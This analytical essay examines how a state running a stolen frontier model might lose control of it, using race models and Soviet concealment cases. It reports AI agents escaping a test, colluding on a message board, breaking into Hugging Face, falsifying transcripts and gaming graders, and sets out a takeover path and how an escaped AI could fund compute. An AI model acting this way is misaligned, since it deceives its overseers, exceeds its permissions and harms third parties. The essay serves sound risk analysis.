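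This is one result from one company, and taking shortcuts on assignments is far milder than trying to escape. The percentages may also differ in other models or with other penalties. The result does show that a training error can make a model harder to supervise while the most visible warning sign improves.

Even developers that know about such dangers make mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, which Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says happened "quite a lot." Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and had once let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. A thief who took only the weights might not know which of these mistakes had affected the model.

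Published safety knowledge is easier to pass on than any other precaution. Google's finding takes a few sentences to explain, and engineers in a sanctioned country could read it online. They would still have to recognize that it applied to their project and persuade their superiors to act on it despite the drawbacks. Lessons that companies keep private are less likely to reach those engineers.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Such redactions may keep useful research from a rogue state, but they may also hide safety lessons, which often concern the details of a training method.

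### How much safety is lost

The best public evidence suggests that, as of July 2026, the missing precautions were not the main reason a model was safe. If they were, losing them would be very serious. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic that misalignment in its models, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

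That was the reviewers' best guess, and they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

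Anthropic also begins its argument with capability, claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then addresses how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were. An exact copy would have the same limits on its abilities and the same alignment training, but not the company's safeguards.

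A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is also capable enough and the safeguards fail. Today's model has a 1% chance of being capable enough, and the developer's safeguards fail half the time. A later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, but the developer has improved its safeguards so that they fail only 10% of the time.

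| Model | Risk at the developer | Risk at a copier with no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| A later, more capable one | 0.5% | 5% |

Someone who copies today's model faces twice the developer's risk, but that risk is still very small. With the later model, the copier's risk is ten times the developer's and far from negligible. The developer's risk also rises despite its better safeguards, so copying is not the only problem.

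A copier whose model is only as capable as today's could still be worse off than the example suggests. It might retrain the model carelessly, making misalignment more likely. It might also give the model more opportunities to do harm, for example by connecting it to the internet and ordering it to break into foreign networks. The model would also need less skill to hide from a team that rarely checks its records than from one with automated monitors. A model that Anthropic would probably catch might therefore go unnoticed elsewhere, even with the same abilities.

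The limit on capability may not last much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the ability of Anthropic's models to automate AI research posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July 2026. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best tests of this ability were also no longer informative, because the models were scoring near the top. A state with weaker tests would know even less about how close its copy was to being dangerous.

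A sanctioned state is unlikely to train a much more capable successor itself, but it could steal or download an equally capable newer model. As models improve, their developers will have to rely less on the models' limited capability for safety and more on alignment training and safeguards, which a state that copies a model may weaken or never receive.

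## Why a state would take risks that others declined

A government that ran an altered copy of a frontier model without most of its safeguards would take a risk that the original developer tried to avoid. It might understand the danger and go ahead because its situation is already bad, or it might not believe in the danger.

### How desperation changes the gamble

Suppose a government values success at W, disaster at D and the status quo at S. If it goes ahead, there is a probability p of disaster, and otherwise it succeeds. The gamble beats doing nothing when

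(1 − p)W + pD > S,

which means that p has to be below

(W − S)/(W − D).

Suppose W = 1 and D = 0. A secure government with S = 0.8 would accept up to a 20% chance of disaster, while a desperate one with S = 0.1 would accept up to 90%. They can agree about the odds and still choose differently. Political scientists call a similar pattern in war "gambling for resurrection." A leader who expects to lose office anyway may prolong a losing war, because defeat would leave him little worse off and an unlikely victory could keep him in power.

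A weak state's project would more probably just fail, leaving things as they were. If q is the chance of success, the gamble is worthwhile when p is below

q × (W − S)/(S − D).

With a 5% chance of success, the secure government would accept only a 1.25% chance of disaster, while the desperate one would still accept 45%. An unpromising attempt with a few smuggled chips could therefore appeal to almost no government except one in serious trouble.

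These thresholds are based only on losses to the state taking the risk. In the first version, with no harmless failures, the desperate government would accept a risk of up to 90%. If a disaster would also take twenty other countries from 0.8 to 0, while success would do nothing for them, a desperate government that gave all 21 countries equal weight would accept a risk of only about 5%.

An isolated government is not necessarily desperate. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and now has nuclear weapons, so Kim Jong Un may rate his own position closer to 0.8 than to 0.1. But a war or an uprising could lower S within weeks, and a ruler who had been careful for years might then start taking risks.

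### What a theft does to the race

The desperation formula leaves out rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

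Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also about what it can then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), or in other words when s is above Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

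s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1.

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If a rival steals enough to cut the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. The original developer still builds the AI first, so all of the added danger comes from that developer taking fewer precautions.

That result requires the developer to know about the theft. Armstrong and colleagues do not model a secret theft, but their payoffs allow a rough calculation. A developer that still believed it led by 0.3 would keep its safety level at 0.6. The thief, actually only 0.1 behind, could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would be about 0.5 from winning and only 0.3 from letting the developer win, so it would overtake.

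| Situation (enmity 0.5) | Who builds first | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Developer | 0.6 | 40% |
| Theft that the developer knows about | Developer | 0.2 | 80% |
| Theft that the developer has missed | Thief | Just under 0.5 | About 50% |

The last row is closest to the rogue-state scenario. Oddly, it is less dangerous than the row above it, because the developer drops most of its precautions after discovering the theft.

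More information generally makes this race more dangerous. The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

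A leading team that sees a rival just behind knows that cutting a precaution would win it the race, while a team that knows nothing about the standings can't tell. Extra teams also usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. If many teams compete in such a race, the winner is likely to be capable enough to win without cutting precautions.

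Secrecy may calm an open race but undermine an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that could make such an agreement, and assumes that rivals see a company's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a company that breaks the agreement can build a bigger lead before anyone can respond. The effect on agreements seems more relevant to a rogue state, which could catch up unseen while everyone else pauses.

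Theft by an isolated state would probably shrink the lead much less than in the example above, because stolen files don't come with chips or staff. With an enmity of 0.5, any theft that left the lead at 0.5 or more would not affect the leader's safety. The model is a better fit for a thief that already has chips and staff.

Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity levels above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A government might have that preference if it expected a rival's AI to destroy it.

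### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people cut corners when they fall behind. In the experiment, 338 participants competed in pairs in a simplified race. In each round, a participant chose Safe development and moved one step, or chose Unsafe development and moved one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised that participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

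Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the researchers found that participants chose Unsafe more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

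The effect of the opponent's last move was fairly robust. The effect of race position was less so, reaching statistical significance in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The Unsafe choices also endangered only the person making them, and a short game between individuals is very different from a cabinet decision. The experiment gives mild support to the idea that pressure from a rival matters more than an appetite for risk.

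### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written into their safety policies that their precautions may depend on what other developers do. In the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

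OpenAI may change this wording. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1 it was still using the existing version to classify its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its pledge to stop training a model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be certain of safety, Semafor reported. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that, under the new rule, Anthropic would no longer halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

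Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," but adds that this situation has not yet arisen. An appendix contains commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations.

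Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026. It had also clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that this candor is better than promises the company would not keep, but raises the concern that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

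A company would struggle to invoke either policy in response to a secret state project. OpenAI's clause refers to a release, and the company would have little to confirm if the project released nothing. Executives who suspected that a hostile government was close behind could still find it easier to argue for speed.

Security is one of the precautions at stake. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends protection roughly at RAND's level 4, strong enough to stop the most capable attackers outside any credible safety regime. A rogue state is such an attacker. But this is an industry-wide recommendation, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. A developer that responded to a theft by cutting back on security would make the next theft easier.

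### One optimist among twenty

A well-meaning government could also go ahead because it misjudged the risks. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the particles, which lowers the temperature for everyone.

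If N actors decide independently and each has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a 5% chance each, two actors produce a combined chance of about 10%. Twenty produce 64%.

In the paper's fuller model, each actor estimates the project's value with a random error that averages zero. The most optimistic actor determines the outcome, because the project goes ahead if any one of them pursues it. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

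In practice, governments' errors would overlap because they read much of the same published research. If all twenty always reached the same verdict, the chance in the first example would stay at 5%. The errors of secret programs that share nothing with outsiders are probably closer to independent. Theft and open release also raise N, the number of actors able to go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good, so a state's desperation would add to the risk they describe. If twenty governments each independently had a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. If one of them were desperate and had a 50% chance, that figure would rise to 81%.

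One proposed safeguard is for each actor to ask what it should believe if all the others have considered taking the same risk and declined. Under one set of assumptions, an actor deciding alone should proceed if it estimates that the action has any positive value, but an actor in a group of four should proceed only if its estimate exceeds 1. A state whose rivals had all held back could likewise treat their restraint as evidence that it had underestimated the danger.

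Other countries' restraint will persuade a state to hold back only if it believes that restraint is sincere. Indian officials described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from building any, as "nuclear apartheid." A sanctioned government could easily say the same of warnings about AI from countries that already have the best models.

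### Why a ruler might hold back

A dictator has his own reasons to avoid an AI system that disobeys. His power depends on people carrying out his orders, and a system that escaped its operators' control would start out inside his own data centers. Fear of retaliation by other governments could make him more cautious.

The first formula's result depends heavily on how bad he thinks disaster would be. If he values disaster at −5 instead of 0, so that losing control is five times as bad as success is good, the desperate government's limit falls from 90% to 15% and the secure government's from 20% to about 3%.

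*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues for a moratorium using a model of two superpowers that can either race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. An uncontrolled system harms both, and the harm can outweigh the value of winning. If the states think the harm is great enough, each sees pausing as in its own interest, and even the weaker one regards racing as suicidal.

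One case in the same model, called "Subversion," resembles the rogue-state scenario. The leader is likely to win but fears a catastrophe, so it pauses. That pause gives the laggard a small chance to overtake, and because the laggard fears a catastrophe less, it races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, as well as opinion polls such as a 2023 survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. We can infer little from this evidence about a ruler who faces no elections and controls his press. Two of the team's seven members work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

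There is better evidence of concern inside one authoritarian state, China. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway improvement in AI could threaten human survival. Researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities also helped write the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues propose. But the essay may be partly diplomacy, and China has far more to lose than an isolated state does.

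A ruler may worry about AI because he fears losing power, but he may also want it for the same reason, since obedient software could replace some of the officials and soldiers who can plot against him. If he worries mainly about plots, he may screen the engineers for loyalty but never ask whether they have tested the model for honesty.

### Accepting a danger and not believing in it

A government that accepts a danger still has a reason to reduce it. In the first formula, the desperate government's expected value from going ahead is 1 − p. Cutting the risk of disaster from 40% to 20% raises that value from 0.6 to 0.8, so the government should use any published safety method whose benefit outweighs its drawbacks. A government that believes the risk is zero will skip even an easy precaution.

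A secure government can also act recklessly if it doesn't believe the risk is high. Suppose it would accept a risk of up to 20% and the true risk is 30%, but its advisers put the risk at 5%. It will go ahead, though better evidence could stop it. The desperate government would go ahead even if it knew the true figure, so only a change in its situation or in how it sees the disaster would stop it.

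The Soviet Union guarded against some risks, accepted others and was unaware of some. Its leaders took great care over who could use nuclear weapons. In the early years they kept warheads in separate custody from the forces that would fire them. Late in the Cold War, Soviet designers considered a system that would launch a retaliatory strike automatically if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), they settled on one that left the final decision to officers in a deep bunker.

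The Soviet state was careless with dangers that fell mainly on other people. At the Mayak plant, which made plutonium for the first Soviet bombs, managers poured radioactive waste into the Techa River from 1949 to 1956, although villagers downstream drank from it. The United States already had the bomb, and Stalin's government evidently thought that going without one was worse than contaminating the river. Soviet scientists also kept developing germ weapons after anthrax escaped from a military plant in 1979.

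The operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous their reactor was. A 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had revealed some of the design's faults, but the authorities kept the lessons from staff at other plants. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button in 1986, they did not know that lowering the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power.

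This is one country's record, and AI differs from both bombs and reactors, but the record suggests that autocrats guard much more closely against people who might seize a weapon than against technical accidents. Loss of control of an AI system could at first look like an ordinary technical fault, and then a ruler's fear of disobedience might do little to make his engineers careful.

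## How control could be lost inside a secret project

No secret state project is known to have lost control of an AI system, so any account of it is partly guesswork. Suppose a sanctioned government has an altered copy of a frontier model and asks a few dozen engineers to make it better at stealing foreign currency. They train it for results, overlook the first signs of trouble, and give it more freedom because their superiors want money quickly. It then does something nobody ordered, and officials hide the problem until the effects reach other countries. Companies and governments have already made most of these mistakes separately, but it is conjecture that one project would make all of them in turn.

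### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, grade failures by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | An AI coding system deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing |
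| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | In a fictional scenario, a system locks administrators out of infrastructure and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion figure is a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. If an AI system disobeyed its operators and stole as much as was taken from Bybit, about $1.5 billion, the loss would slightly exceed that threshold.

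Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for a cost estimate. They classed eight as Bounded and four as Strict. Because they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, their scale doesn't suit a failure that costs little but can't be undone, such as a dormant copy of an AI model on an unknown server. They also warn that people can lose control gradually and be unable to say when it happened.

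### Training on results alone

The engineers would probably use reinforcement learning to make the copy better at stealing, with an automated grader to score each attempt. Their grader might check only whether money arrived. A model trained this way could learn to do either what its operators want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the operators want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of these it has learned.

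*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a single training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy might learn that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones, and another would learn the reverse. If each copy was more likely than the other to use the marks it had been taught the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

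The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and users and, as a control, between the grader and fictional European laws. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little over the run, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

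| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the late version, believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68:

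(0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68.

For the early version, the figure is about 2. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report. The late version could therefore look very honest, but only while it predicted that honesty would benefit it.

The study covers one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main coding tests and uneven in the other two. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably.

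A sanctioned state could run much less reinforcement learning than OpenAI, which might weaken the effect. But Redwood Research, a small nonprofit, produced something similar in two open-weight models, which anyone can download. It rewarded the models for any program that passed its tests, and both learned to cheat by altering the tests. After this training, the shift toward the grader's preference on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A secret project's results might therefore depend heavily on which model it copied.

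A model can seek a high score without trying to escape. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to cause trouble mainly where supervision is missing or flawed, and suggest that in the extreme case it might try to take over the scoring.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran their own code on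 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check the agents were trying to pass.

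OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how elaborate cheating became more common, and was reinforced, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Some of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A government that won't accept failure could easily give its own system impossible orders.

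OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and finds unauthorized internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to the message board and let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, the security team opens an incident, makes repairs and lets testing resume |
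| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

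The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI learned of its role about a week after the attack peaked and disclosed it the next day. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

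OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A state that took only the weights would have neither the monitor nor ChatGPT's surrounding software.

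### Why a secret project would find out later

The victim of the break-in had its own security team and could talk to OpenAI. Outside investigators then spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but their access was limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the period they could examine and that both sides agreed to leave out some questions, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. State attorneys general also took an interest, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. California law includes loss of control among the serious incidents that frontier developers must report.

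A secret project would have almost none of this. If its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company might still have stopped them without learning where they came from. The project's managers could hardly contact Hugging Face to exchange information about the attack. They might also have no second team with the time or authority to question the first.

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few dozen people in a secret project would check whether an AI could be trusted, and that a similarly small group of leaders would decide which warnings to take seriously. Those leaders would have reasons to believe their decisions had been safe, and would treat anyone who spoke out as a traitor. The essay is about an American project to build AI that matches the best human experts at every mental task. It doesn't offer evidence for its argument,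 but the argument seems stronger for a state where an engineer who complains could go to prison.

Staff under a harsh government might check their work obsessively because they fear punishment for an accident. That would make a loss of control less likely if they could report a fault without being blamed for it. Otherwise, the same fear gives them an equally good reason to hide it.

### Wider access under pressure

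A new hacking system would probably start with limited access. Operators might approve each step and keep it off the internet between operations. Keeping it offline permanently would help preserve secrecy and make escape much harder, but a system built to rob foreign exchanges needs some way to reach them.

Approving every step takes a lot of work. If the system proposes 5,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If a minister demands twice as much money by the end of the year, the easiest way to save labor is to stop checking most of the actions.

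Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead organizations everywhere to give AI systems broader permissions in more important settings. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. In a small example they give, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option. Because the agent also had a way to pay, it was able to buy something, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases.

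No public evidence shows how a secret state project sets its AI system's permissions. The conjecture requires only that the people who want results have more authority than those who check the work. The government doesn't have to be unusually reckless, since companies face similar pressure from competitors.

### Actions nobody ordered

In a project devoted to theft, the operators might not recognize an unauthorized action. If they tell the system to rob one exchange and it robs two, they gain more money and have little reason to object. OpenAI did not want its agents to break into any real company, so the intrusion was plainly a failure once OpenAI knew about it. A hacking unit would have to distinguish the foreign networks it had chosen from those the system had chosen.

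A secret project's records might also be wrong. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, and the examples the investigators found were small and fairly obvious. But the investigators could not rule out more extensive falsification, which would have been harder to find.

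Some agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical." A state that had trained its copy to stop refusing orders might get fewer such objections, although nobody has tested that. OpenAI also regained control, stopping the tests and locking away the main model's weights. The incident looks like a Deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, because no public estimate of losses comes near $1.4 billion.

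Cotra, one of the investigators, found it far more alarming than that suggests. Compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, she felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She describes a path in which agents run a hidden operation on a company's computers, weaken the monitoring and draw newer models into it. The company hands them more and more of its work, until they control how it builds AI. In August 2026 she expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, but the later steps are her speculation.

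That path fits a leading developer better than a sanctioned state, where the agents would have few new models to recruit and much less computing power to use. The early steps could still happen in a small project, especially if it relied on the same AI system to write its software and monitor its network.

### Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

On April 2, 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took hospital records. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992, as Russia's president.

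Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples from the victims. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died farther along the same line. The Soviet government kept up its explanation for 13 years, even though outsiders suspected the truth within about a year.

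The Soviet government hid the Chernobyl accident for less than three days. The reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986. On the morning of April 28, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometers away. Forsmark's staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. But other Swedish stations detected the same fallout, and the wind direction suggested it had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

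Concealment had also begun inside the Chernobyl plant. According to Adam Higginbotham's *Midnight in Chernobyl* (2019), the plant's civil defense chief, who had a better radiation meter than his colleagues, warned that levels were extremely high. The director dismissed him and passed on a much lower figure, which was just the highest reading the other instruments could show. Leaders in Moscow therefore made their first decisions with bad information, before they had decided what to tell anyone else.

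A secret AI project could repeat both kinds of concealment. If the system damaged only the project's own computers, outsiders might learn as little as they did about Sverdlovsk. If it attacked foreign networks, the victims would notice, as the Swedes did, but would find the attack harder to interpret. Fallout carries chemical evidence of its origin and travels with the wind, whereas an attacker can route traffic through computers in several countries. Investigators who traced the attack to a state known for hacking would assume that it was deliberate. Admitting that the system had acted alone would embarrass the government, and other countries might not believe the admission.

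Delay could also do more harm with software. The spores at Sverdlovsk killed people for weeks, but the release was over within hours, and the spores did not adapt to what officials did. An AI system could keep acting and adapting while the government denied that anything was wrong. The height of the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and OpenAI then took longer than that to discover that it was responsible.

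### Effects beyond the border

The simplest way for harm to reach other countries is for a system with access to foreign networks to do more there than its operators intended. For example, it might disable a bank's servers while covering up a theft. The system could do all of this without escaping from the project's own data center.

A copy running abroad would be harder to stop, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs about 16 H200 chips, so it would have to break into a data center or rent space in one. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting the chips for one copy would cost about $420,000 a year. A system that secretly kept 1% of a $1.5 billion theft could pay for roughly 35 copies for a year. No AI system is known to have done this, and a cloud provider might notice the payments or the activity.

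Stix and colleagues point out that even a Strict loss of control could begin in a single country. But nearly all the concrete mechanisms available to an altered copy of a current model would cause at most Bounded damage.

### Would stronger AI systems contain it?

The project's weakness might keep the damage small. Its chips would be in one or two buildings, where someone could cut the power, and every escaped copy of the AI would need scarce hardware. Defenders abroad would also have better AI. If the state's AI were four to eight months behind the best models, companies and governments could use those models to find software flaws first and to search for escaped copies.

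Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more general version of this argument in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). If humans have AI systems that do what humans want and are as capable as a hostile system, they can copy any strategy it uses to gain influence. Each side's influence should then depend on the resources it starts with, so a system with 0.1% of the world's computing power should end up with roughly 0.1% of the influence.

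Hugging Face's response supports the optimists. Its security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. They had already begun using open-source models to reconstruct what had happened when OpenAI's teams contacted the company. Those models were probably weaker than the ones behind the attack, which suggests that a prepared defender doesn't always need the strongest AI.

However, cutting the power works only if the operators know about the problem and are willing to lose the system. OpenAI failed to notice its agents' attack for about a week, despite having some of the world's best AI. A government that depended on the system for money might wait much longer to shut it down. Outsiders could turn it off only with the government's help, or through sabotage or force. Once copies were running elsewhere, even the government could not switch them all off.

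Isolation may also fail. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. Models from Meta and Anthropic have also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. A sanctioned project with fewer security specialists would probably do worse, unless it kept its system completely disconnected.

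Stronger AI also protects only the places where people use it. GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had installed them, so defenders need to do more than find flaws first. If a million organizations use a vulnerable program and defenders' AI helps 99% of them fix it in time, the other 10,000 are still exposed. Christiano's argument is about who gains influence in the long run, but a system that gained very little influence could still shut down hospitals.

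The defenders would also have to trust their own AI. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, and they had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. They never caught it lying, but they could not rule that out. Governments tracing a fast-moving attack would have even less time to check their systems' output.

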